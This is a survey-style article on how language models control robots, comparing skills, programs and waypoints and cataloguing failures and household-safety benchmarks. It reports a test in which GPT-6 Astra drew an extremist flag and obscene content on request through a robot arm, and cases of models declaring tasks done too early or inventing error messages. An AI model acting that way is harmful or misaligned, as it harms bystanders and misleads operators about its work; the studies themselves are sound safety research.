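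### One call at a time or a whole program

*Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Astra that had the same functions and trained policies. One version used single calls, and the other used short Python programs that could check results and try again on their own. Each version attempted the same 700 simulated task instances once.

Astra succeeded in 71.7% of the instances with programs and 63.1% with single calls. It solved 96 instances only with programs and 36 only with single calls. If the two methods were equally good, each would win about 66 of these 132 on average, with a standard deviation of about 6, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck. On the instances that both methods solved, programs also cut the number of model calls from 17.0 to 8.7 and the cost from $1.63 to $0.74.

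Part of the programs' advantage comes from the limit of 40 model calls, or 100 for the longest tasks. In 52 of the 96 instances that only programs solved, the other version had used up its calls. With more calls, it might have solved some of them. In the other 44, it failed for other reasons, including luck, since a trained policy can succeed in one run and fail in the next.

The ALRM tests showed almost no difference between calls and programs, but only on simple pick-and-place tasks. Programs help more when a robot has to measure, check and retry. In one case, both versions dropped a moka pot on the way to the stove. The program then used the shape of the lid to calculate how the pot was lying, turned it upright and set it on the burner.

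Si and colleagues also tried programs on RoboDojo, this time without any trained policy and without a function for picking, placing or grasping. Astra succeeded in 51.6% of trials, compared with 22.5% when it chose one gripper target at a time in the RoboProbe study. On precision tasks, success rose from 4.0% to 37.3%. But the two systems differed in more than the form of the commands:

- Astra used high reasoning effort with programs and medium effort in the RoboProbe study.
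- The instructions contained notes on using the functions, while RoboProbe's instructions described each task and its scoring.
- The programs could call `locate`, which finds a named object in the images and measures its position, size and orientation.

The `locate` function is a concept-level command for perception. Astra supplies the word "mug", receives coordinates, and then chooses its own movements. The function probably explains much of the gain, since better position information also helped in *JustRUA*. Si and colleagues didn't test the programs without `locate`, so its share of the gain is unknown. Even with `locate`, Astra failed every trial in which it had to press buttons a given number of times, a task that the best trained policy completed in 96% of trials.

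### How much detail Astra can handle

*Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao et al., 2026) compared gripper positions with joint angles as commands for Astra on 20 simulated tasks from RoboLab, a single-arm benchmark, with three trials per task. Astra succeeded in 43.3% of trials with absolute gripper positions and in the same share with absolute joint angles.

But Astra often wrote code to calculate the joint angles from a gripper position. When Wu and colleagues took away the software for this calculation, success with joint angles fell to 20.0%. Astra also succeeded less often when it had to specify every small step of a movement (40.0% of trials) than when it gave a target a short distance ahead and the software filled in the steps (58.3%).

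Success was highest, at 58.3%, when each command ran for 8 control steps before the next look. It was 40.0% with 4 steps, 43.3% with 15 and 21.7% with 30. Astra tended to choose similar targets whatever the number of steps, so longer commands made the arm move more slowly and use up its time. Very short commands could end before the arm reached its target.

Sharper images mattered more than most changes to the commands. Success rose from 65.0% to 83.3% when the images were 640 by 360 pixels instead of 224 by 126. In a separate test of position estimates, the sharper images reduced Astra's average error from 14.1 to 9.1 centimetres. Success rose again, from 83.3% to 90.0%, when Astra could send several movements together, but with 60 trials per version this is a difference of four trials and could easily be chance. The drop in time per episode, from 14.6 to 10.5 minutes, is more convincing.

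Astra had to give its most detailed commands in a walking test with a simulated humanoid. For every half second of movement, it had to supply 1,625 numbers describing the robot's height, speed and joint motion, which a trained controller tried to follow. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* reports five attempts on one obstacle course, none of which reached the goal, even though notes from each attempt were available in the next. In the best attempt, the robot stayed upright for 30 seconds and came 2.6 metres closer to the goal, while a specialised motion generator finished the course in 13 seconds. Astra had the right route, but its numbers often didn't produce a coordinated stride.

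### When a trained policy helps

The same study also compared Astra alone with a *hybrid*, in which Astra supervises the VLA policy π0.5, much as other models had supervised MolmoAct. The two models still share control over movements rather than using a library of named skills, but the comparison tests whether Astra benefits from π0.5's ability to control movement.

| Simulated tasks | Astra alone | Hybrid | π0.5 alone |
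|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, 10 tasks with two arms | 26% | 48% | 16% (published results) |
| RoboLab, 10 tasks with one arm | 98% | 92% | 36% |
| RoboCasa, 15 household tasks with a mobile robot | 33% | 39% | 23% |
| 10 tasks for hands with fingers (score out of 100) | 16.6 | 61.6 | 44.2 |

The policy helped most with robot hands that have fingers, where a grasp requires many small, coordinated movements. π0.5 had learned from 100 demonstrations of each of these tasks. The hybrid did much better than either Astra or π0.5 alone. Astra changed only 12% of the hybrid's movements, mostly to recover from missed grasps, dropped objects and bad placements.

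On RoboDojo, too, the policy had been trained on the benchmark's tasks. On RoboLab it had no such training, and the tasks were mostly simple pick-and-place ones that Astra could already do, so the policy had little to improve. Its poor suggestions may have wasted some of Astra's decisions, but the difference between 49 and 46 successes in 50 trials is too small to rule out chance.

On RoboCasa, the hybrid did better on single tasks the policy had been trained on, succeeding in 52% of trials compared with 28% for Astra alone. Astra alone did better on new combinations of tasks, with 56% to the hybrid's 36%. Overall, the hybrid completed 29 of 75 episodes and Astra alone 25, a difference that could well be chance ($p = 0.52$). The two versions also differed in how they handled history and feedback.

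Astra could also give the RoboCasa policy a new instruction, such as to work on one part of the task first, and did so in 66 of the 75 episodes. This is closer to a concept-level interface, since Astra chooses the words and the policy chooses the movement. But Astra could correct the movements in the same episodes, so the results don't show how well the instructions would have worked alone.

Wu and colleagues tested delegating to a VLA policy separately from correcting its movements. When Astra could choose at each step between moving the arm itself and handing control to the policy, success fell from 90.0% to 58.3%. Astra handed over most of the work even when the policy was unreliable. When the policy proposed each movement and Astra refined it, success rose to 96.7%.

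Removing a trained policy can sharply lower Astra's success rate, as Si and colleagues found when they compared single calls with programs. On simple RoboCasa tasks, success fell from 78.9% to 45.6% with single calls and from 86.7% to 65.6% with programs. On longer RoboCasa tasks, it fell from 34.4% to 7.5% with single calls and from 39.4% to 20.0% with programs. On RoboTwin, a two-arm benchmark, programs did about equally well with the policy (69.2%) and without it (68.8%). Even a strong model therefore still needs some trained skills, though not all of them.

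### Do stronger models outgrow skills?

Older models did better with ready-made functions, but Astra did no better with named skills. One explanation is that only weaker models need skills. Another is that the skills Astra received in *JustRUA* weren't very useful. These studies alone can't show which explanation is right, because they differed in tasks, functions and feedback as well as models.

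Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, compared many models with the same skills, although in computer games and not on robots. They used NetHack, in which a player explores a dungeon, and MiniHack, a set of smaller tasks based on it. A model could use single game commands, a library of 78 coded skills such as `explore` and `fight_melee`, or both. In NetHack, 14 models produced these averages:

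| Commands | Deepest dungeon level | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|
| Single game commands | 1.19 | $4.35 |
| Skills | 2.88 | $0.59 |
| Both | 2.79 | $1.36 |

The benefit of skills generally grew with model size. Among the Llama models, the smallest got 1.7 times as deep with skills as with single commands, and the largest got 3.0 times as deep. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, also did much better with skills, reaching level 4 in 84% of games, compared with 3% without them.

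Unlike skills in a game, a robot's skills also have to supply precision. A command to move one square in NetHack moves the player exactly one square unless something is in the way, so the skills mainly saved the model from making many small decisions. Since every game starts on level 1, an average of 1.19 means that models with single commands made little progress. A model that could play well without skills might show a different trend.

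Having both kinds of command helped when a skill was missing. In one game, a guard asked the player to drop some gold, but the library had no skill for that. GPT-5 used single commands to drop the gold and leave the vault, then went back to `explore`. When Cupiał and colleagues removed groups of skills, performance generally dropped less for models that could also use single commands.

A simple calculation can combine the two explanations. Let $q$ be the probability that a skill completes one step of a task, and $r$ the probability that the model completes the same step with its own movements. In the earlier example of eight independent steps, $q = 0.95$ gave a success rate of 66%. A model with $r = 0.80$ would succeed only 17% of the time on its own. A better model, with $r = 0.97$, would succeed 78% of the time on its own, so using the same skills would lower its success rate.

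A stronger model can therefore stop needing a skill, but only if it becomes better than the skill at that step. In *JustRUA*, $q$ and $r$ were probably almost equal from the start, since the skills used Astra's own gripper positions. The second explanation therefore fits this result better. The tests with fingers and on RoboCasa also support that explanation, because there Astra had access to abilities it otherwise lacked and often did better. RoboLab fits the first explanation, but the policy in that test succeeded only 36% of the time, which makes it a weak comparison for a model that succeeded 98% of the time.

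A better test would give a weaker and a stronger model the same three interfaces: plain gripper targets, skills like those in *JustRUA*, and skills that find the object and choose the grip themselves. Researchers would first measure how reliable each skill is from the same starting positions, and would give every version the same images, history and time limits. If stronger models need skills less, the third interface should help the stronger model less than the weaker one, even though the skills are equally reliable for both. If the *JustRUA* skills were simply poor, the third interface should help Astra wherever that interface's skills are more reliable than Astra's own movements.

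Such a test would need far more than 111 episodes to detect small differences. If success rates are around 30% and the episodes are independent, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points requires about 3,700 episodes per interface. That would cost about $18,000 per interface at $4.94 per episode, the cost of plain targets in *JustRUA*. Detecting a difference of 10 points would require only about 330 episodes per interface, or $1,600.

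## Where does the abstraction leak?

Every command leaves out details, and usually the component that carries out the command takes care of them. With `place(mug, shelf, beside=bottle)`, a hidden detail can cause an abstraction leak in seven ways:

| Hidden detail | How it can spoil the command |
|---|---|
| Which object or place a word refers to | "Left of the bottle" can mean the robot's left or the user's |
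| Preconditions | The skill works only if the gripper already holds the mug |
| Geometry and reach | The mug fits beside the bottle, but the fingers around it don't |
| Force and contact | The mug touches the bottle and tips it over |
| Timing | Someone moves the bottle while the arm is on its way |
| What counts as finished | The mug is on the shelf, but the gripper hasn't let go |
| What the feedback leaves out | The skill reports "failed" without a cause |

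Direct control has fewer hidden details, but a gripper position also says nothing about force, for example, or about whether the task is complete.

### The same model with skills and with waypoints

*Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboMME, a benchmark of 16 simulated tabletop tasks that require memory. For example, the robot has to count how many times it has done something, keep track of a cube while containers hide it and swap places, or copy a movement from a video. Each task has 50 test episodes, for a total of 800.

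In the main test, Astra chose waypoints, and a motion planner moved the arm to them. Astra received one front-camera image for every 0.15 seconds of simulated time, plus a wrist image at each decision. It also received the gripper's position and the camera data, but not depth or the positions of objects. All images and its earlier answers stayed available throughout the episode.

Astra succeeded in 737 episodes, or 92.1%. The best trained policy on the benchmark's leaderboard had reached 60.8%, and a system in which Astra planned subtasks for a policy trained on RoboMME had reached 79.1%. Human players scored 90.5%, but they used skills instead of waypoints. These systems differ in too many ways to attribute Astra's higher score to the waypoints alone.

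Jedlicki and colleagues then gave Astra the same kind of skills as the human players. Astra picked a point in the image and a skill from a fixed list. An *oracle*, a planner with access to the simulator's exact data, carried out the skill on the object nearest that point. Astra no longer had to position the gripper, yet its success rate was only 77.8%.

Much of the shortfall came from missing or wrong information. When Astra used skills, it got an image only every 1.5 seconds and had no wrist camera. The benchmark's prompt for one task also described a skill incorrectly. The team supplied ten times as many images on five tasks and corrected the prompt on a sixth.

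| Interface | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Skills, with the original images and prompts | 77.8% | 30.8% |
| Skills, with denser images and one corrected prompt | 92.3% | 31.9% |
| Waypoints | 92.1% | not tested |

On the 300 episodes affected by these changes, Astra solved 119 that it had failed before and failed 3 that it had solved. GPT-4o newly solved 26 and newly failed 17, a difference that could be due to chance. A missing image matters only to a model that could have used it, so the same interface can leak for one agent but not for another.

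The choice of interface can still matter, despite the nearly equal scores of 92.3% and 92.1%. On a task where the robot has to move a cube as shown in a video, Astra succeeded in 86% of episodes with skills and 54% with waypoints. When the task was to pick up the same cube again after a shuffle, it succeeded in 78% with skills, even with the denser images, and 100% with waypoints. Each test was run only once. The team also made some choices about prompts and images after seeing results on the test episodes, so all the corrected scores may be somewhat too high.

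### What went wrong in 63 episodes

Jedlicki and colleagues examined every failure of the waypoint version. Most of them fit the kinds of hidden detail listed above:

| What happened | Episodes | Hidden detail |
|---|---|---|
| Astra declared the task complete too early | 25 | What counts as finished |
| A positioning move pressed a button | 12 | Contact |
| Astra pressed a button too late | 11 | Timing |
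| The planner found no path to the target | 5 | Geometry |
| The arm kept moving towards a target beyond its reach | 4 | Reach, and a missing error message |
| Astra's answer was not a valid command | 3 | None |
| Other handling errors | 3 | Various |

The invalid answers, which included numbers written partly in words, such as "0. seventeen", have nothing to do with abstraction, but the first five rows account for 57 of the 63 failures. So waypoints leak too, mostly in contact, timing and the end of the task, and hardly at all in which object to use.

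### Whose left, and where is "me"?

RoboMME's front camera faces the robot, so the robot's left appears on the right of the image. The instructions don't specify whether left and right are the robot's or the image's. In an earlier run, Astra read the directions from the image and failed all 50 episodes of a task that depended on them. The team then added a sentence to the prompt explaining that left and right are the robot's and that the camera shows them mirrored. In the final run, Astra succeeded in 49 of the 50 episodes, which raised the overall score by about 6 percentage points.

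A sentence is easy to add, but someone first has to notice that it is missing, which here took 50 failures. A description that was once correct can also go out of date, as one did by design in *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), a test by the company Andon Labs. In an office, language models operated a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arm. They used commands such as `navigate_to`, `take_photo`, `view_map` and `dock`, while standard software handled localization and obstacle avoidance. This let the team test the models' decisions without a trained policy for movement.

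Each of six models attempted six tasks five times. Three people did the same tasks with the same tools through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the office layout beforehand.

| Task | Best model | All six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 80% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has left their desk | 0% | 0% | 100% |
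| Wait until the user has taken the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a route in short stages | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| The whole delivery | 40% | 27% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score among the models, 40%, while the people averaged 95%. The models all date from 2025, and five trials per task are too few to rank them, but the gap between the models and the people is large.

In the third task, a user asked the robot to bring the butter "to me". The map showed the user's desk, but the user had gone elsewhere. The robot had to notice this with its camera and then ask or keep searching. No model did so in any of the 30 trials. `navigate_to` had worked correctly each time the robot reached the desk, but the user was no longer there.

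The usual fix is to let the agent ask the user what a word refers to, but asking too many questions also causes failures. A Gemini model that Google had tuned for robots failed three of its five full deliveries because it asked too many questions, despite instructions to ask only when necessary.

### Conditions that only the programmer knows

The prompt in RoboMME incorrectly stated that the gripper reopens after the button-pressing skill, when it actually stays closed. Astra kept pressing the button, presumably because a closed gripper looked like an unfinished press, and succeeded in 14 of 50 episodes. After the team corrected the description without changing the skill, Astra succeeded in all 50.

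A correct description can still omit a condition that follows from the robot's build. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's o3 model to Mobipick, a real wheeled robot with one arm, through skills such as `navigate`, `perceive`, `pick` and `place`. Mobipick's camera is on its arm, so when the robot is carrying a box with something inside, it can't look at a table without tipping the box over. But it also shouldn't put anything down on a table it hasn't looked at.

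The researchers explained this in the prompt and asked the robot to take a box containing a multimeter from table 3 to table 2. The robot first drove to table 2 and looked at it, a step that one could not infer from the name `place`. It then fetched the box and put it down in the space it had already seen.

Writing such rules takes a lot of work. Lima and colleagues often had to repeat an important rule in several parts of the prompt, such as the description of the robot, the operating rules and the examples. Even then, o3 broke some rules on long tasks. In one test, it put a box on a table without checking again for free space, which caused no problem because the table still had plenty of room. The experiments were demonstrations and didn't report success rates, so it isn't clear how often this happens.

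Nobody can list in advance every condition that a skill depends on. In Andon Labs' office, a model tried to drive a wheeled robot down stairs. The model began to avoid stairs once the team told it that the robot had wheels, but Sharrock and colleagues doubt that anyone could spell out all the physical limits of a more complex robot. Software can check some preconditions before a skill starts, as in HoloAgent-0, but only those that a programmer has defined and a sensor can measure. The Mobipick robot, for instance, could not directly sense whether it was holding an object.

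### A target the arm can't reach

A plan that is correct in words can still fail by a few centimetres, which is how hierarchies violate the downward refinement property. When a user told Mobipick to pick "any tool I can use to screw with", o3 chose a screwdriver over a power drill because the screwdriver was lighter, although the prompt included a warning that it was harder to grasp. The arm's planned movement would have hit the table, so the user pressed the emergency stop. The robot waited, then picked up the drill when the user asked for it instead.

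Astra had a problem of this kind with waypoints in four RoboMME episodes. It lifted the correct container, then chose a spot to put it aside that was too far in front of the robot. The planner accepted the target. The arm stopped 6 to 7 centimetres short, but the command kept running for 1,096 to 1,453 control steps, and each episode allowed only 1,300. Astra received no error or new images meanwhile, so it could not choose a closer spot. A cap on each motion, like the one in *JustRUA*, would have given it the chance to do so.

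The obvious fix is to reject targets beyond the arm's reach, but an exact check has to calculate whether the arm can reach the position with the gripper at the required angle. A simple distance cutoff would be crude. Astra gave 11 commands that sent the gripper at least 18 centimetres forward on RoboMME's scale. Ten of them took 581 steps or more, yet five of those ten episodes still ended in success. The agent also needs another turn after the error. In five other episodes, the planner reported that it had found no path, but the benchmark counted this as a failure and ended the episode.

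Sometimes the model has information about geometry and doesn't use it. In Butter-Bench's route task, each command could move the robot at most 4 metres, so the models had to divide the trip to the kitchen into stages. They had a map, but repeatedly chose points on a straight line to the kitchen that passed through walls. Claude Opus 4.1 arrived in three of five trials. Sharrock and colleagues attribute these successes to luck, since failed attempts sometimes made the robot drift around the corner until the kitchen was less than 4 metres away.

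### When "close to the button" means pressing it

In the RoboMME task StopCube, a cube slides back and forth across a target. The robot has to press a button so that the cube stops on the target, for example on its second pass. Astra often tried to wait just above the button. When it meant to press, it chose heights of 0.8 to 1.8 centimetres. In 12 failures, it described its last movement as positioning and chose a height of 3.2 to 4.0 centimetres, but the fingertips pressed the button anyway, too early in 11 of the 12 cases.

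A waypoint specifies where the gripper should go but not what it will touch on the way. Astra could have waited higher above the button, but the press would then have taken longer, and it already pressed too late in the other 11 StopCube failures. A robot with touch sensors can move down until it detects resistance and then stop. This works well for putting a mug on a shelf, but not for a button that reacts to the first light touch. In the October tests of Astra with touch sensors, force readings given as text greatly improved success on contact tasks, but the model has to choose a new movement after each reading.

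Describing an object's properties in words may not help much either. Laurente-Ticong reports that in a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis added a breakable dish to its humanoid test and told the models the dish was fragile. Seven models still broke it at least once, including GPT-6.2 Astra, the top scorer in the main test. A skill could translate "fragile" into a limit on grip force, but someone would have to choose that limit for each kind of object. If the limit is too low, the dish slips out of the hand and breaks.

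### Events in the middle of a skill

An agent that makes decisions only after one skill ends and before the next begins can't react to events while a skill is running. Lima and colleagues also used their system in simulation with Valdemar, a farm robot that drives to a series of points and scans the plants there. When the battery ran low, o3 interrupted the round, drove the robot back to its charging station and later continued where it had left off. But it could check for such events only after a skill ended. If the battery dropped below the threshold just after a long drive began, the robot might keep driving away from the charger until it reached the next point.

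The prompt specified when o3 should check for events, but o3 followed this irregularly and sometimes checked several times in a row. Lima and colleagues tried several changes to the prompt without solving the problem. Having a separate program watch for events and cancel the skill is more reliable, but every skill then needs a safe way to stop. A robot that is driving can brake, but if the program cancels `place` while the mug is halfway over the edge of the shelf, the robot has to secure the mug before it stops.

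Lima and colleagues also suggest dividing long actions into shorter segments with a check after each one. That gives the agent more chances to react but adds waiting time. Astra averaged 18.3 seconds per response in RoboMME. At that speed, splitting a one-minute drive into six segments would add five responses and about a minute and a half of waiting.

### When is the task done?

The largest group of failures in RoboMME came from the task of moving a cube to a target. A video shows whether the robot should carry the cube, push it with the closed gripper or push it with a stick. Astra solved all 21 episodes that required carrying, but only 5 of the 17 that required pushing with the gripper and 1 of the 12 that required pushing with the stick.

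In all 23 failures, Astra described the method correctly at the start but declared the task complete with its gripper closed, and in 11 cases it was still holding the stick. For both kinds of pushing, the simulator counts the task as complete only if the gripper is open at the end. A person watching might well have accepted the result if the cube was on the target. If all 23 had passed, Astra's overall score would have been 95.0%. Because the open-gripper condition has little to do with the goal, these failures are weaker evidence of poor control than the accidental button presses.

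In Butter-Bench, the missing condition did matter to the goal. The robot had to deliver the butter to a user and then return to its charger. Grok 4 announced its arrival and called `dock` six seconds later, before the user could have taken the butter from the tray. In one successful trial, Claude Opus 4.1 told the user it would leave once they had taken the butter, then called `wait`. Even people succeeded in only 67% of trials on this task, so the instruction was probably not very clear.

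A programmer can write `deliver(butter)` so that it ends only when the user confirms. But the skill then needs a rule for users who never answer, and every new task needs its own stopping condition. Without one, the agent invents its own. Nobody had told o3 how far to charge Valdemar's battery, so it stopped at 80%, 90% or 100% in different runs.

Another option is to have a second model check whether the task is complete. Lima and colleagues added one because o3 sometimes explained how to do a task and then stopped without moving the robot. The second model reads the log and can tell o3 to continue. It can detect that the robot has done nothing, but it has only the log, so if a skill wrongly reports success, the second model is likely to miss the error too.

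Better motor control alone doesn't solve this problem. *HumanCLAW* (2026) had nine models steer a simulated body through short, named movements in 1,218 episodes of finding an object, walking to it and interacting with it. The framework removed balance and motor errors, so a fall couldn't make a good decision fail. The best model still succeeded in only 16.8% of episodes. The models lost track of where the body was, whether it had reached the goal and whether it had bumped into something.

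### Failure reports without a cause

While Andon Labs was developing Butter-Bench, the robot's charging dock malfunctioned when the battery was low. Claude Sonnet 3.5 called `dock` and received a timeout error. It suggested that the robot's sensors might not be detecting the dock, or that the low battery might be interfering. Both guesses were reasonable, but the model couldn't determine from a timeout which was right, or whether the dock itself was broken. It kept receiving the same request to dock, and after more than 20 attempts it was producing pages of jokes and invented error messages about corrupted memory. Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce this with newer models.

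Lima and colleagues warn that if a skill doesn't report why it failed, the language model may make up a plausible but wrong explanation. They didn't measure how often this happens. A wrong explanation can be worse than none, because the agent then acts on it. If `pick(mug)` fails because the mug is out of reach, but the agent decides that the handle is slippery, it may try one grip after another instead of moving the robot closer.

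Mobipick's skills extract a short diagnosis, such as an unreachable pose or an infeasible grasp, from the software's logs. For each diagnosis, a programmer has to anticipate the failure and find a way to detect it, and some failures are hard to anticipate. When Mobipick reached for a bottle of bleach, a cable on its arm became too tight and triggered the emergency stop, and a person had to step in before the robot could finish the task.

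A report of success can also be wrong or out of date. Berman and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot dog that walked by itself while a model chose its speed and direction. In one task, a turn stopped short and the model had to notice this in the next camera image. In another, invisible walls blocked the direct route to a goal. The results suggest that a model can get better at catching one kind of hidden error while getting worse at another. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the incomplete turn, but 3% on the invisible walls, compared with 15% for Opus 4.6.

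### Does better feedback close the leaks?

Some of these leaks were fixed without giving the agent more control over movement. In RoboMME's skill test, one corrected sentence recovered 36 episodes and the denser images added a net 80, with the same list of skills. Naming the cause of a failure or rejecting an unreachable target works the same way. The agent learns a fact that stays true while it thinks, then chooses a different skill or target.

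StopCube is different because the relevant fact changes within seconds. In the skill version, Astra could call a waiting skill that always ended 1.5 seconds before the cube had to stop. Calling it again after that did nothing, and Astra succeeded in only 24 of 50 episodes. Jedlicki and colleagues then added denser images, a message whenever an action had no effect, and a note that pressing takes about 1.5 seconds and that the robot should press once waiting no longer has any effect. With these changes, Astra succeeded in 43 episodes. But it no longer had to judge the cube's movement, because the oracle had already computed the right moment and the message revealed it. The team therefore left this result out of the 92.3%.

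With waypoints, Astra had to get the timing right itself, and the simulator paused while Astra generated each response. In one episode, the cube reached the target after about 2 seconds and again after 6. Astra took 18.3 seconds per response, so if the cube had kept moving, it would have crossed the target four or five times before the next command. More images would help Astra predict the cube's movement, but it still couldn't correct a press that was already under way.

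For events this fast, low-level control has to run in a component faster than the agent. The agent could call `press(button, when=second_pass)`, and a small program could track the cube and start the press at the right time. The command would still specify a goal, and the agent would still decide which pass counts. But someone would have to write and test the program, so this fix rebuilds low-level control inside the interface.

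Contact with objects that don't move is an intermediate case. The mug stays still, so even a slow model has time to read the forces and lower the gripper by another centimetre. But if the agent has to do this throughout `place(mug, shelf, beside=bottle)`, it is controlling the arm directly and the skill saves it little work. It makes more sense for the skill to handle ordinary contact and report only the cases it can't resolve, as HomeBody does with failed grasps.

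More feedback also helps little if an agent ignores the feedback it already has. In Butter-Bench, people scored 95% with the same map, camera and commands as the models. They could see that the desk was empty and that a wall stood between the robot and the kitchen. In principle, the models could see this too. For those tasks, a better model would probably help more than a more detailed interface.

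## How far does a fixed set of commands limit what the agent can do?

If a household robot accepts only two commands, `pick(object)` and `place(object, place)`, its agent can't make it pour bleach into a glass or turn on the stove, because no command does either. This holds however capable or confused the agent is, whereas a written rule against pouring bleach works only if the model follows it. Software can also check the arguments. If the robot shouldn't touch knives, a programmer can leave `knife` off the list of allowed objects, and every call that mentions a knife will fail before the arm moves. A person can also read a short list of calls and approve it.

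The best argument for a concept-level interface as a safety measure is that it limits what the agent can do. It applies the principle of least privilege from computer security, under which a program gets only the permissions it needs for its job. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) connected GPT-6 Astra to a real arm through general programming tools and asked it to draw an extremist flag, an obscene figure and a line of profanity on a whiteboard. Astra drew all three, in one trial each. A robot that can only move objects between named places couldn't have drawn any of them.

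Leaving out a command only prevents the robot from performing that action deliberately. A robot without a `pour` command can still knock over the bleach while reaching for the mug, much as Astra accidentally pressed buttons in RoboMME while positioning the gripper. The robot can also cause some harmful results using the commands it has.

### 420 calls and 13 trillion sequences

If the robot knows 20 objects and 20 places, `pick` allows 20 different calls and `place` allows $20 \times 20 = 400$. A person who spends ten seconds on each of these 420 calls can review them all in 70 minutes. But the number of possible sequences of five calls is

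$$420^5 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{13},$$

or about 13 trillion. Most of them can't work, since the robot can't place an object it isn't holding. With one gripper that starts empty, the robot has to alternate between picking and placing, which leaves $20^5 = 3.2$ million sequences. At ten seconds each, reviewing those would take just over a year without a break.

The result also depends on the starting scene. If each object can start in any of the 20 places, there are $20^{20}$, or about $10^{26}$, starting arrangements, without counting whether the stove is on. A reviewer who approves all 420 calls has therefore decided what the agent may ask for, but not which states of the kitchen are acceptable.

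The call `place(towel, stove)` is harmless on a cold stove but can start a fire on a hot one. A reviewer could remove it from the list, since the robot rarely needs it. `place(pan, stove)` is harder to remove because it is useful for cooking, but it is dangerous if the pan is empty and the burner is on. Removing every call that might cause harm would leave a robot that can do very little.

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) defines hazards by the properties of the objects involved. For example, wiping a burner with a cloth is ordinary cleaning if the burner is off and cold, but a hazard if it is hot. The benchmark contains 41 hazards of this kind. *EMBGuard* (2026) gives another example of a robot about to wipe a sink that has an electric blender in it.

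Some hazards appear only when the robot combines several steps. *PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan that turns on a burner and then puts napkins beside the stove. Someone who checks each step against the initial scene would approve both, because the burner is off in that scene. In a task from *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the robot moves a pan from the heat to a wooden board at a user's request, and has to remember that the pan is hot when the user then asks the robot to put it in their hands.

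Farag and colleagues tested nine models on single actions and whole plans. They described scenes in text so that errors in reading images couldn't affect the results. The models first judged 1,000 actions as safe or unsafe, and the best was right 92.6% of the time. They then planned 243 household tasks in scenes with an average of 12 potential hazards. Gemini-3-pro completed 78.2% of these tasks safely, and no other model reached 65%.

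Part of this gap arises because a plan also has to complete the task. But even a model that judges single steps well will probably miss at least one hazard if a task contains enough of them. If a model recognises 92% of hazards and a task contains 12 independent ones, the model recognises all of them with probability $0.92^{12} \approx 0.37$.

### The same skill on a tray and on a stove

If an agent calls `place(power_bank, stove)`, the trained policy that carries out the command might detect the danger. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether VLA policies do this. Its 51 household scenarios use a small set of skills, such as picking and placing, inserting and pouring. Each hazardous scenario has a safe twin that requires nearly the same movements, such as putting a power bank on a tray instead of a cooktop. If a policy can complete the safe version but stops before completing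 the hazardous one, lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason.

The team trained four policies on 1,000 demonstrations of safe tasks only, then tested them on ten pairs of scenarios. For two of the policies, they report these averages:

| Policy | Safe tasks completed | Hazardous tasks completed | Hazardous tasks nearly or fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| π0 | 36% | 33% | 61% |

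The last column includes trials in which the robot reached a position where harm was imminent, even if it then dropped the object. Without this measure, a clumsy policy could look cautious. When the task was to insert an object into a power outlet, a policy called NORA succeeded slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% compared with 36%) but reached the dangerous position more often (62% compared with 46%). As training made the policies better at safe tasks, they also completed more hazardous ones.

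Chen, Gao and colleagues then ran π0 on a real arm, with 100 trials per instruction and harmless stand-ins for the dangerous materials. π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. When the task was to hand an object to a soft mannequin representing a baby, it succeeded in 89% of trials with the safe instructions and 82% with the hazardous one.

These policies were trained only on demonstrations of completed tasks, so it isn't surprising that they didn't refuse. Still, restricting the agent to a few well-tested skills offers no protection here, because the hazardous tasks use the same skills as the safe ones. Training a skill better can make it more reliable in hazardous tasks as well as safe ones.

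Training can also teach a policy to stop. The team added an equal number of examples in which the robot approaches a hazardous task and then returns to its resting position. On the real arm, the completion rate for hazardous tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while the rate for safe tasks stayed about the same, at 47.4%. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs of tasks that look or sound alike, such as handing different objects to a baby. The team also tried a separate model that judged the instruction and the camera image before the policy could do harm. It detected every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in the test but none of the hazards to property, which include throwing away valuables. Both methods help by adding a judgement about the situation, which the list of skills doesn't contain.

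### Unsafe plans made from 18 safe skills

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests the models that choose commands, whereas HazardArena tests the policies that carry them out. It has 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 safety risks. A model completes each task by choosing from 18 fixed skills, such as opening something or placing one object on top of another. The model receives new images after every action, so it may discover a hazard partway through, such as a dirty plate inside a cupboard.

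The simulator checks safety at particular steps. If the robot puts an apple on the dirty plate and wipes the plate afterwards, the final scene looks fine, but the run counts as unsafe because the plate had to be clean first. The researchers also varied how much the prompt revealed about the risks:

| Safety reminder in the prompt | GPT-4o: completed | GPT-4o: completed safely | Gemini 2.5 Pro: completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: completed safely |
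|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consider possible hazards | 81.3% | 33.8% | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| Identify the hazards first, then plan | 53.8% | 33.8% | 75.0% | 52.5% |
| The exact safety conditions | 76.3% | 67.5% | 66.3% | 58.8% |

When given the general reminder, GPT-4o violated at least one safety condition in more than half of the tasks it completed. When it had to identify the hazards first, it completed fewer tasks and no more of them safely. When given the exact conditions, it doubled its share of safe completions using the same 18 skills. The skills were therefore sufficient for many more safe plans than GPT-4o had found, and it mostly failed to recognise when it needed them.

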